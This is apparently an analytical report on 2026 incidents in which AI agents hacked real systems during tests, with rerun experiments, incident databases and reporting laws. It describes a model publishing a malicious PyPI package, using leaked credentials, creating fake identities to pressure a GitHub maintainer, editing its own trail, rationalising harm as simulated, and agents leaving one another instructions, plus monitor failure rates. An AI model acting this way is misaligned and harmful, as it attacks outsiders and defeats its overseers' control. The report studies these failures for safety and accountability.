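The researchers checked Claude's reasoning partly by changing the information it had. Correcting a false belief should end the attacks if the belief caused them, so if the attacks continue, the belief was at most part of the cause.

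Mythos 5 worried them most. It reached the real internet about 30 actions into a run of 1,881. It had read that an employee of the invented company regularly installed a software package that nobody had registered on PyPI, the public site programmers use to install most Python software. It planned to register the name itself and publish malicious code under it. It needed an email address to open an account, so it looked for a phone number to get one, and then for cryptocurrency to pay for the number. It eventually found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked.

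Fifteen outside systems installed the package before PyPI removed it, less than an hour after publication. Anthropic thinks all of them belonged to security companies that check new packages for malware. One system leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to enter the live database of the company that owned it.

In one experiment, the researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of information that the model had received after its actions in the incident. The copies judged that 79 per cent of the pieces came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled only about 1 per cent as signs of the real internet and had described 72 per cent as part of the simulation. It did not address the question for the rest.

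Mythos 5 could therefore recognise the signs of a real system. But the researchers asked the copies directly whether the evidence was real, which nobody had asked the original. The copies also had none of the earlier context, which presumably included the prompt's false statement about internet access. Someone who trusted that statement would have some reason to read ambiguous evidence differently, so this comparison alone cannot show whether the original was biased or made a reasonable inference.

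Another method was to stop the transcript at many points, insert a question from a human and see how the model answered. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to uploading the package, up to about 88 per cent of its answers acknowledged that its actions might affect the real world. That share fell to about 15 per cent by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package at about action 1,400, even as evidence that the internet was real kept growing.

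Mythos 5 also acknowledged possible harm more often when the question promised that no operator would see the reply, in 27 per cent of answers compared with 13 per cent ordinarily. When it admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56 per cent of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7 per cent. In one exchange it put the chance that its target was real at 5 per cent. When asked why it was going ahead, it called the figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to between 1 and 2 per cent.

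Those contradictions show that some answers were not honest reports of a settled belief, but they don't show which ones. The wording of a question also changed the results.

### Changing the evidence

Reruns with edited evidence avoid this difficulty, because researchers can measure what the model does as well as how it explains itself. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 at action 67, just before it committed to the upload, and added signs that the environment was real, such as genuine certificate details. The model then wrote that its target might be real in about 88 per cent of runs, up from about 11 per cent, but it still acted outside the test environment in about 45 per cent. Adding signs of reality at an earlier point in the transcript also made no clear difference to its actions.

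This is the best evidence against the July explanation. In most of these reruns, Mythos 5 had acknowledged that the target might be real, and it was no less likely to continue.

Mythos 5's beliefs about the target did affect its behaviour in the most clear-cut case. When the researchers added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22 per cent of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so. A careful security tester would want to know that a target was within bounds before attacking it, but Mythos 5 stopped reliably only when it had unambiguous information that the target was out of bounds.

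The original prompts had not stated which systems were within bounds, so the researchers also tried adding a message that limited Claude to the systems named in the task. Mythos 5 stopped in 90 per cent of reruns when this was the latest message, but in only 40 per cent when it came three turns earlier. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect. In July the company had suggested that a prompt with clear limits would probably have kept Claude off the internet. The later result gives some reason to doubt that such a prompt would have kept working through hundreds of actions, although the researchers did not test an instruction given at the start.

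The model in an edited transcript resumes a run that already contains questionable behaviour, which is a weakness of the method because it may continue behaviour it would not have started. Anthropic also relied on AI programs to classify most of the results, and its staff could not check them all. The company trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single percentage.

Finally, the researchers examined activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. One tool turns activations into short plain-language descriptions. In 44 of the 234 actions (19 per cent) in which Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated, the tool's description indicated that the environment was real. Another tool found slightly more traces of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" where the written reasoning expressed no doubt. In about 4 per cent of the answers in which Mythos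 5 claimed that its actions were harmless, the first tool's descriptions repeatedly suggested that it was rationalising.

Anthropic treats these readings as weak support, and the case against Mythos 5 would be much the same without them. The tool's descriptions can include made-up details, and one such as "building a justification for continuing" may only summarise what the model was openly writing.

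### The other three models

Opus 4.7 responded to different evidence. It already described its target as a real company, so adding a record of the company's registration hardly changed its behaviour. It interacted with the company's site in 67 per cent of reruns, compared with 69 per cent before. When the researchers added a banner forbidding access, the figure fell to 23 per cent, and nearly all of those interactions were reading pages or data. A direct note from the operator reduced the figure to zero.

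This incident is therefore closer to a mistake than the Mythos 5 one, because missing information about permission explains much more of it. Anthropic still calls the behaviour reckless because Opus 4.7 almost never considered whether it had permission. When the researchers asked who had authorised the attack, it answered every time that nobody had, which it could have worked out before deleting the account.

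The reruns undermined the most hopeful finding in the July report, that the internal research model had recognised a real company and stopped. Researchers restarted the model from that point, and it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of reruns, so it may have stopped the first time by luck. Anthropic adds that a model with a small chance of stopping at each step may still stop eventually, if the chances are independent.

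The setup is more to blame here too. The test environment had automatically shut down the model's target after 24 hours, so the model could not finish its task. When the researchers gave it a way to end the task without penalty, the model did so every time, within four turns of finding the target gone.

The early version of Opus 4.6 had also tried to give up after recognising that it had accidentally made its own target unreachable. It issued the command to abort, which failed because of a fault in Anthropic's harness, and tried seven more times during the run. Anthropic considers this incident less worrying than the others because the model tried to stop, though it has examined it less thoroughly. Still, the model never checked whether it had permission to attack the machine it found next.

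Anthropic's first search had missed this case. After finding it in August, the company searched about 481 million transcripts from a much wider range of tests and training. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. Using Claude as the reviewer is risky because biased reasoning can mislead a monitor as well. One of Anthropic's monitoring programs flagged about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, but about 50 per cent when researchers removed the reasoning. The wider search did find the Mythos 5 incident again, which is some reassurance.

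### Comparing models in a replica

Four incidents involving four models are too few to compare the models fairly, so Anthropic built an exercise and ran several models through it. The only solution was on a simulated internet, outside the systems the models were permitted to use. Anthropic counted an action as severely harmful if the model faked an identity, planted malicious code, deceived a person or broke into an outside system. In a separate set of ordinary programming tasks, models could succeed only by probing or breaking out of a simulated sandbox.

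| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did much better than Mythos 5, but in the hacking exercise they did no better than the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The improvement was clearer in the programming tasks. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the worst of its production models in every replication, but by its own figures, Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave the sandbox more often.

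These percentages do not estimate how often the models would cause harm in real use. An AI program ran the hacking exercise and tried to provoke bad behaviour. In every run in which Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1 did something severely harmful, the model had first correctly stated that its environment was simulated. Mythos 5 had done the same in about three quarters of its harmful runs. In the others, it had accepted that the systems were real but dismissed the people as bots or actors.

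Mythos 5 did severe harm more than twice as often as any other model. All the models faced the same kind of exercise, so a misconfigured environment cannot explain this difference, which makes it more informative than any of the rates.

### A decision made in training

Anthropic searched Mythos 5's training for the origin of the bias and found no single cause. Many training tasks use mock websites, and in about 0.025 per cent of its training episodes Mythos 5 justified reckless, dishonest or destructive acts on the grounds that a site was fake. The sites were fake, but Anthropic thinks such training may incline models to assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure. The behaviour became rarer as training went on, so training does not seem to have rewarded it consistently.

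Anthropic did identify a decision that probably made matters worse, its choice between two trained versions of Mythos 5. One had practised on deliberately impossible tasks, where it was rewarded only if it accepted failure and did not try to get round the obstacle. The other was trained without these tasks and was also penalised for asking the user unnecessary questions. This second version scored slightly worse on alignment tests, though within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic chose it.

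Anthropic now considers leaving out those tasks a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained with more of them averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, compared with about 4.1 for Mythos 5. The misalignment thus resulted partly from a product decision, which is the kind of evidence the Raines' lawyers want for a design-defect claim.

### What Anthropic still maintains

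Anthropic describes the configuration error as the proximate cause and still believes that none of the four incidents would have occurred if the environments had been closed to the internet as intended. That belief is sound, and the September findings do not contradict it. As in the revised verdict on Chernobyl, the earlier cause is still accepted, but the emphasis has moved to a fault in the design.

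Anthropic's remedies changed with its emphasis. In July it concentrated on securing test environments, monitoring them more closely and checking outside suppliers. In September it added alignment tests before release, including a misconfigured exercise with no permitted solution, and committed to more training on when to stop.

Anthropic also maintains that the misalignment was narrow. In each of the four incidents, a single copy of Claude pursued its assigned task without coordinating with other agents or trying to hide what it had done. The company thinks similar behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack. It also says the filters on its released models would have blocked the three incidents it studied closely.

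Mythos 5 tried to leave the sandbox in 59 per cent of runs on Anthropic's own programming tasks, which did not involve hacking. This gives some reason for doubt about ordinary use, but the tasks could not be completed without leaving the sandbox, and Anthropic does not know how often users set Claude impossible tasks. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) includes a smaller case in which nobody had asked for an attack. In July, while trying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, which marked it as spam.

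### Meta, Google and Irregular

Dan Lahav, Irregular's chief executive, said at a conference in London on 3 November that the fault lay in isolation controls that had been misconfigured for the tests, not in models subverting safeguards. Bloomberg reports that he attributed the incidents to human error and time pressure and called the repair "actually very straightforward". Irregular had made the repair within a day.

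Lahav's statement covers more than Claude, since Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all disclosed hacking incidents in tests that Irregular oversaw. It agrees with Anthropic's account of how the models reached the internet, and it is easier to believe because Lahav was accepting blame for his own company. However, he has published few technical details, and an 11,000-word post he wrote in August did not explain what had gone wrong.

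Lahav's explanation also does not cover what the models did after they got out. Developers such as Anthropic are Irregular's customers, so Lahav had a commercial reason not to criticise their models, although nothing he said about the settings appears to be false.

The important question for Meta and Google is whether their models would also have continued after receiving evidence that their targets were real. Bloomberg mentions no study by either company comparable to Anthropic's, but each could find out with similar reruns. The companies could also learn a lot by pooling their records, since Irregular had tested models from all of them. They would need to count both the runs that ended in an attack and those in which a model found an open connection but left outside systems alone.

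### Tests with intended internet access

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found similar behaviour in tests where it had deliberately given agents internet access so they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve hacking challenges on simulated networks. In ten of these runs, an agent went beyond its task and took action against real people or organisations.

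| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. When someone challenged it publicly, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

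The runs are a useful comparison because they lacked the accidental connection that Anthropic and Irregular blamed. Anthropic noted this difference in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* on 31 August. AISI also does not list a false statement about internet access among the causes, so the excuse Anthropic offered for Claude in July does not seem to apply. All seven models had internet access, but Mythos 5 misused it in 21 per cent of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3 per cent.

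However, several factors complicate the comparison. In some runs, a fault in the prompt led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it could not solve the challenge without exceeding its limits. AISI does not think this fully explains the behaviour, because the agent also exceeded its limits in some runs where it had all the instructions it needed. The runs were also not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others and explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them. The nine bad runs may therefore represent fewer than nine separate decisions to exceed the limits. Some of the other models may simply have been less capable of mounting an attack.

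Human decisions also contributed. AISI had switched off the developers' filters and had no system designed to monitor the tests as they ran. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it thought models with alignment training would not need that instruction. An accidental connection therefore cannot explain the runs, but poor planning still could.

AISI's tests also weaken two of the reassurances that Anthropic drew from its own four incidents, in which Claude had not hidden its actions or worked with other agents. In the tests, Mythos 5 tried to disguise what it had done, and agents cooperated by leaving one another instructions.

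Anthropic's first response again focused on testing. It told reporters that the incident showed the need to discuss "how to safely evaluate increasingly capable AI agents", according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). But it also promised an investigation, and on 23 October it published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI released its own study the same day. It treated security and alignment as separate matters, saying that a test environment has to prevent harm however the model behaves, and that investigators still need to ask why the model behaved as it did (AISI, 2026).

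*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar but less pronounced problems in other developers' models.

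AISI gave Mythos 5 a summary of the model's work so far, edited to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected with the test. The rate of attacks did not fall, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. The article also reports that the model's invalid arguments always favoured the conclusion that its targets were simulated. Random errors would sometimes have favoured the conclusion that they were real, so this pattern is good evidence of bias.

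When Anthropic replayed the AISI incident from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 started the attack on the GitHub project in 83 per cent of reruns, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models, as Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. Once the attack had begun, Anthropic found it very hard to get the model to abandon it, even by telling the model that it was dealing with real developers.

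That is a worse result than in September, when a plain statement that a host was real ended the attack by its original route. The two incidents differed in many ways, so it is hard to know why the result was worse. The momentum effect may be part of the reason, if information in a summary loses influence as the model keeps working.

Newer models did better in these studies too, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about why, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The models' training may have improved, or the models may have become better at recognising a test. If they are recognising tests, lower rates in a simulation are weak evidence of how they would act on the real internet.

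Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers count bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. In July Anthropic had cited such reasoning to excuse its models. The PyPI incident shows that a model can mistake the real internet for a simulation, so testers cannot safely assume that a model will behave better outside the laboratory. The recommendation could still lead testers to overstate the danger when a model correctly recognises an imitation website, since attacking one harms nobody.

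Both organisations have asked METR for an outside review. Anthropic's agreement runs for an initial eight weeks and lets METR see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, who may share confidential information. AISI was still working out the scope of its review in August. METR does not appear to have published its findings on either case yet, so the public still has to rely on Anthropic's own account of how it trained Mythos 5. Anthropic has published the transcript of the attack on PyPI, so outsiders can check that part.

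## How incident databases and reporting rules record causes

Few AI incidents leave a public transcript like the one from the PyPI attack, so researchers who study what usually goes wrong with AI systems turn to incident databases. The editors of these databases work mainly from news reports, so a cause that a company or journalist names in the first few days can become data for later studies.

### From a news story to a database entry

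The AI Incident Database (AIID), a non-profit project, opened in November 2020 and was modelled on aviation safety databases. Specialist teams investigate aviation accidents and publish their findings, but the AIID has no investigators. According to *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025), anyone can submit a published report through a web form, and editors decide whether to add it. Contributors need only a "plausible argument" that harm occurred. In March 2025 the database held 962 incidents, based on 4,743 reports.

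The AIAAIC repository, which covers incidents and controversies involving AI and other automated systems, also relies on people to review cases. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor that uses AI to find and classify news stories.

The AI Incident Database's entry for the AWS outage, *Incident 1442* (2026), rests on very little independent evidence. Editors created it on 5 April 2026, six weeks after the Financial Times broke the story. In June its only source was still The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake* (2026), which retold the Financial Times report. Editors later added two more retellings, by Engadget and Gizmodo, along with Amazon's rebuttal and a developer's blog post. The post, *How an AI Bot Named Kiro Took Down AWS Cost Explorer* (2026), repeats press accounts and gives the root cause as the permissions that Kiro inherited.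 Nearly everything in the five sources comes from Amazon or from the Financial Times's anonymous informants.

Sometimes it is unclear whether an AI system was running. In *Death by AI*, Tuovinen searched all three collections for deaths and found more than 30 fatal crashes of self-driving or partly self-driving vehicles. Most of the vehicles were Teslas, and in many cases it was unclear from the reports whether Autopilot was on. According to Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, American regulators found many crashes in which the system had handed control to the driver less than a second before impact. Recording the human as the driver at impact would be accurate but misleading, because the system had been driving until just before.

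### One outage, several recorded causes

The AIID's main fields identify the developer, the deployer and the harmed party. A developer is whoever produced all or part of the system, and a deployer is whoever was responsible for it in use. For the outage, Amazon Web Services is both, and its customers are the harmed party. Kiro and Cost Explorer are also listed as developers and deployers, apparently by mistake, since the definitions cover only organisations and individuals. None of these fields records a cause. Amazon's denial is in the written description, so anyone who analyses only the fields will miss the dispute.

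The AIID also applies a causal taxonomy that Peter Slattery and colleagues developed at MIT. It has fields for entity (a human, an AI system or neither), intent and timing. A program coded the outage as caused by an AI system, unintentionally, after deployment. The AIID defines the entity as whichever is "presented as the main cause", so this field records how the reports described the cause. The program also assigned the risk category "lack of capability or robustness". Another MIT category covers AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones, but a coder would need Kiro's log to choose between the two with any confidence.

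OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), an automated entry, attributes the outage directly to a malfunction of the AI system. It mentions Amazon's claim of user error but concludes that Kiro's actions were "central". It also calls Kiro's changes "unauthorized", although both Amazon and the Financial Times said Kiro had permissions that allowed them. In this case, both classifications followed the Financial Times' account, which was published first, rather than Amazon's.

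The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in Washington sorts AI harm by six mechanisms. Harm by design, misuse and attacks on AI systems all involve an intention to do harm. The three unintentional mechanisms are AI failures, failures of human oversight, and integration harm, which occurs when someone puts a working system into an unsuitable setting. CSET counts an event as AI harm only if the system's behaviour is directly linked to the harm.

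Only the MIT and OECD codes in the table's middle column are on record. The others come from applying each scheme's definitions to the two accounts of the outage.

| Scheme | If the Financial Times' sources are right | If Amazon is right |
|---|---|---|
| AIID fields | Amazon developed and deployed the system, and its customers were harmed | The same |
| MIT causal taxonomy | AI, unintentional, after deployment | Human, unintentional, after deployment |
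| OECD monitor | Malfunction of an AI system | Use of an AI system |
| CSET mechanisms | AI failure and failure of human oversight | Failure of human oversight, or no AI harm if Kiro's role was a coincidence |
| Ezell and colleagues | A poor decision by the agent, excessive access, and software that passed on the engineer's permissions | Mainly excessive access |

The MIT entity field requires a choice that the evidence cannot support. The framework for agent incidents by Ezell and colleagues avoids this by recording a chain of system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. To use it, investigators need the agent's activity logs, documentation of the system and preferably access to it, and details of the tools the agent used. Existing databases hold almost none of this information.

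Ezell and colleagues illustrate the problem with EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential data. The researchers could name likely factors of every type from public information, but they could not tell from it whether Copilot had failed to recognise the instructions as malicious or had recognised them and complied anyway, the distinction that matters most for judging alignment.

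Logs may also be deleted before anyone asks for them. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for only 30 days by default. The press did not report the AWS outage until about two months after it happened.

### What the counts measure

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) analysed 499 incidents from the AIID and AIAAIC. Two researchers practised on a random tenth of the cases, coded the rest independently and settled disagreements by discussion. They could assign several failures to one incident.

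| Stage at which the failure arose | Incidents | Share of 499 |
|---|---|---|
| Use | 301 | 60% |
| Development and evaluation | 118 | 24% |
| Design | 112 | 22% |
| Release | 9 | 2% |

Malicious use alone appeared in 198 incidents, many involving deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video). The researchers argue from these results for prioritizing non-technical measures such as public disclosure, AI literacy and careful regulation.

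That is reasonable advice about deepfakes, but the study is poor evidence about agents. Only three of the incidents involved AI-generated code. The researchers also looked for the failures closest to the harm, which favours the last step. Zwetsloot and Dafoe made the same complaint about the accident and misuse labels. None of the 14 failures in the results describes a model that disregards its instructions in pursuit of a goal. Someone classifying such a case would have to file it under something like a failure of common sense. As Amazon describes it, the Kiro outage would probably count as "improper use", because the engineer had not properly reviewed the agent's work.

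The press's choice of what to cover skews the record in the same direction. Li and colleagues warn that sensational and easily understood events, such as deepfakes, may be over-reported. Faults in design and development may be under-reported, partly because companies have had little reason to publish what they find in their own tests.

Hoffmann studied a random sample of 200 AIID incidents and got a different result. AI failures contributed to 89 of them, more than any other mechanism. Her sample covered all kinds of AI, including facial recognition and driver assistance, so the two studies do not contradict each other. In another 48 incidents, almost a quarter, she could not tell whether a user had misused an ordinary model or a developer had built a harmful one, because the reports did not identify the model. She expects press coverage to exaggerate misuse relative to less spectacular mechanisms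 such as integration harm.

Outsiders can rarely see how a company made its decisions, so she assumed that harm was unintentional unless there was evidence that the company had designed the system to do harm. This is fair to companies, but it tends to give the more lenient code to those that keep their records private. She acknowledges that many borderline cases involve negligence or reckless disregard, which don't fit a choice between intentional and unintentional harm.

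Richards and colleagues use press reports to study how people respond to incidents, while accepting that the reports are a poor guide to technical causes. They compared all 962 AIID incidents with the 48 (5 per cent) for which editors had tagged an official response from someone allegedly responsible. They found no pattern of greater accountability where the responsible party was easy to identify. Many incidents in which a large technology company had both developed and deployed the system drew few or no formal responses. Incidents with no known developer or deployer, mostly deepfakes, produced the strongest demand for new laws. They also found tentative evidence that organisations harmed by AI received more substantial responses than individual users, such as a formal investigation instead of a blog post.

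So naming a company in a database does not mean anyone holds it accountable. The figure of 48 is probably too low, because a response counts only if somebody submits it and an editor tags it. Amazon published its rebuttal in February 2026, but the AIID entry did not include it in June. Tagging can also overcount responses, since the entry now labels Engadget's news article a response as well. The researchers caution that sampling bias heavily affects their statistics, and they put more weight on comparisons between similar incidents.

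### Collections that start from model behaviour

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists cases in which an agent deliberately acted against its user's intentions, regardless of who had set its permissions. It had 44 cases by May 2026. METR scores each case for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and for deception. Twenty-five cases involved both. In five cases, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from its logs.

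Companies, rather than journalists, chose many of the cases on this list. Twenty-one come from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, three from an OpenAI post, and two from companies that shared them anonymously. The other 18 are from METR's own tests, where it found more than 100 successful attempts at cheating and picked the most interesting. The list therefore cannot show how often agents misbehave or whose agents are worst, and Anthropic's large share may only reflect how much it publishes. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report. It also used Claude Opus 4.7 to grade severity, although seven of the cases come from that model's system card.

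In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched more than 183,000 transcripts shared on X for signs of scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. They identified 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold, so growing interest does not seem to explain the whole increase, though growing use of agents might.

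The headline number includes much more than scheming, because an incident could qualify as "scheming-related" if the model took a single action against its user's intentions, even if it hid nothing. Screenshots can also leave out the setting that explains an agent's behaviour, as Matt Robb's did after Muse gave out his address. Collections built from such posts can make the agent look more at fault than it was, and a company's statement can do the same to the user.

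Shaffer Shane and colleagues argue that databases built on news stories are likely to miss technical incidents in which nobody dies. News-based counts can also lose a lot of detail. The Loss of Control Observatory, which AISI funds, recorded more than 300 cases in July 2026 of AI systems escaping control, lying, ignoring instructions or otherwise acting harmfully, nearly twice the number in June. The OECD monitor recorded a news story about these findings as one entry, OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026).

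The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, rates incidents by the behaviour involved. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* places the break-ins of summer 2026 at Level 2 on a scale that starts at 0, citing deception, scheming and unauthorised acquisition of resources, among other behaviours. The rating does not depend on who misconfigured the sandbox, but it relies on contested labels. Ó hÉigeartaigh, for instance, saw no scheming in the attack on Hugging Face.

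### What companies have to report

Reporting laws could fill some of these gaps, because companies have logs that journalists lack. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days of discovering it. The Act defines four categories of critical safety incident.

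| Category in SB 53 | Further condition | The Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or their alteration or theft | Death or bodily injury | Nobody was hurt |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | The risk must be of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | Far less harm |
| Loss of control of a model | Death or bodily injury | Nobody was hurt |
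| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring | It shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and happens outside a test designed to elicit such deception | Arguable |

In *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Pho (2026) reports that the Act did not cover OpenAI's break-in, and that the Act's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, considers this omission a mistake. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024. That bill would have required a report when a model autonomously did something no user had requested and this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if no one was injured.

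The gap is odd because SB 53 already requires large developers to assess the risk that a model will evade oversight during internal use, as Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* points out. They have to plan for such an event but may not have to report it. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen the Act. It wants developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. That wording describes what a model does, whatever the cause, but the quoted proposal mentions only monitoring, not reporting.

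The European Union's AI Act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to an outcome such as a death, serious damage to property or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code of practice. The third draft of the code, quoted by Ezell and colleagues, called for an account of the chain of events and a root-cause analysis, and the final version of July 2025 keeps both. Developers who follow it report which of the model's outputs led to the incident and what contributed to them, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed. Ezell and colleagues objected that the EU had not explained how to do this analysis or what information to use.

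### Whether a company can avoid a category by naming another cause

California's injury and damage thresholds exclude most incidents from reporting, whatever their cause. Even if OpenAI had called the Hugging Face break-in a loss of control on the first day, it would not have had to report it in that category.

Which cause is recorded matters more when someone is hurt. SB 53 does not define loss of control. If an agent left a misconfigured sandbox and injured someone, its developer could argue that staff had made a configuration mistake but had never lost the ability to stop the model. That argument would probably succeed under the strict definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and fail under the one in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill.

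The deception category is also open to argument. A regulator could say that when OpenAI's agents tried to fool a scorer, they were deceiving the developer to get round its monitoring. OpenAI could reply that an exam scorer is not a safety control. It would have more trouble claiming the exemption for tests, because ExploitGym measures hacking and was not designed to elicit deception. A company could also say that its model was mistaken, not deceptive, as Anthropic argued in July.

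Anthropic did not revise that explanation until September, so a report filed within California's 15-day deadline would have included the original one. Under the Act, a company must describe the incident and say why it qualifies, but does not have to provide a root-cause analysis.

European developers cannot exclude an incident from the EU's definition by blaming a user or a setting if the AI system contributed even indirectly to the harm. They have more freedom in the analysis, which they write themselves. A company could truthfully name an open network path as the root cause without rerunning the model to see what it does when a path is open. The code's final report is not due until 60 days after the company has resolved the incident, which allows time for such experiments.

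A company risks more by filing a false report than a narrow one. SB 53 sets fines of up to $1 million per violation and protects whistleblowers, so an employee who has read the logs can challenge the company's classification. Members of the public can also report incidents, but they rarely have the logs. California exempts the reports from its public-records law and will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. Unless companies publish more themselves, the editors of public databases will still depend largely on press reports.

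## Whether the attributions hid alignment failure or loss of control

Incident databases are not enough to determine whether blame kept people from examining the models, because editors often record the cause that a company or journalist named first. What people said and did after each incident is more useful evidence.

If the claim is right, incidents attributed to a user, a hostile state or a wrong setting should lead to remedies that address those causes and leave the model as it is. Public discussion of alignment should also begin only after the developer has named its own model as a cause. Either prediction could prove wrong if officials demanded changes to a model whose developer had blamed a user, or took no interest in the training of a model whose developer had blamed the model.

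### Remedies after each group of incidents

| Incidents | First cause named, and by whom | Later revision | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot deaths | The product's design (families) | OpenAI replied that the user had misused ChatGPT | Parental controls, crisis safeguards and chatbot laws |
| GTG-1002 | A Chinese state group (Anthropic) | None concerning the model | Banned accounts and better detection |
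| Agent errors | User error (Amazon); the product or its suppliers in some other cases | Muse's user found that he had given it a broad permission | Peer review, clearer permissions and separate databases |
| Hugging Face | Models that escaped a test (OpenAI) | In August OpenAI added misalignment and its own failures | Halted tests and official inquiries |
| Other test break-ins | Misconfigured tests (Anthropic) | In September Anthropic added misalignment | Secured test environments, then alignment tests and more training |

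After the chatbot deaths, companies and legislators mostly tried to protect young users. OpenAI added parental controls and tightened its safety measures, according to Axios' *7 danger moments that show AI's darker side*. In October 2025 California passed SB 243, which requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a protocol to prevent content about suicide and self-harm, and to remind children every three hours that they are talking to software. OpenAI first accused Adam Raine of misuse that November, so the accusation cannot have shaped the law.

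In December 2025, dozens of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and other developers about sycophantic and delusional replies, and asked for outside audits of the models. Their concern was a tendency that models acquire in training, which goes well beyond age checks. But OpenAI had itself described the problem that spring, so the letter fits the prediction that alignment comes up only after a developer has raised it.

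The response to GTG-1002 focused on attackers. Anthropic banned accounts and improved its detection. Congress held a hearing, which *What Makes a Warning Shot?* criticizes for covering the campaign alongside quantum and cloud computing. By July 2026 OpenAI was asking security teams to apply for access to its models' hacking abilities. Such limits can keep a capability away from criminals, but they do not change how a model responds to a suspicious request from someone who has access.

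The remedies companies announced for agent errors also left the model unchanged. Amazon required peer review, Replit separated test databases from live ones, and Meta promised to explain a permission more clearly.

The Hugging Face hack drew a much larger official response. OpenAI halted the tests and stopped using the unreleased model. On 3 August the leaders of the House of Representatives' cybersecurity subcommittee called Sam Altman in for a briefing, citing questions about how rigorously OpenAI secured and monitored its testing environments. Fifteen Republican state attorneys general wrote to him the same day. They told OpenAI to keep its records, protect whistleblowers and stop the tests until it could show it could run them safely, according to Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (2026). Three weeks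 later Alabama announced its own investigation. *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack* (Gold, 2026) reports that the state also issued a subpoena.

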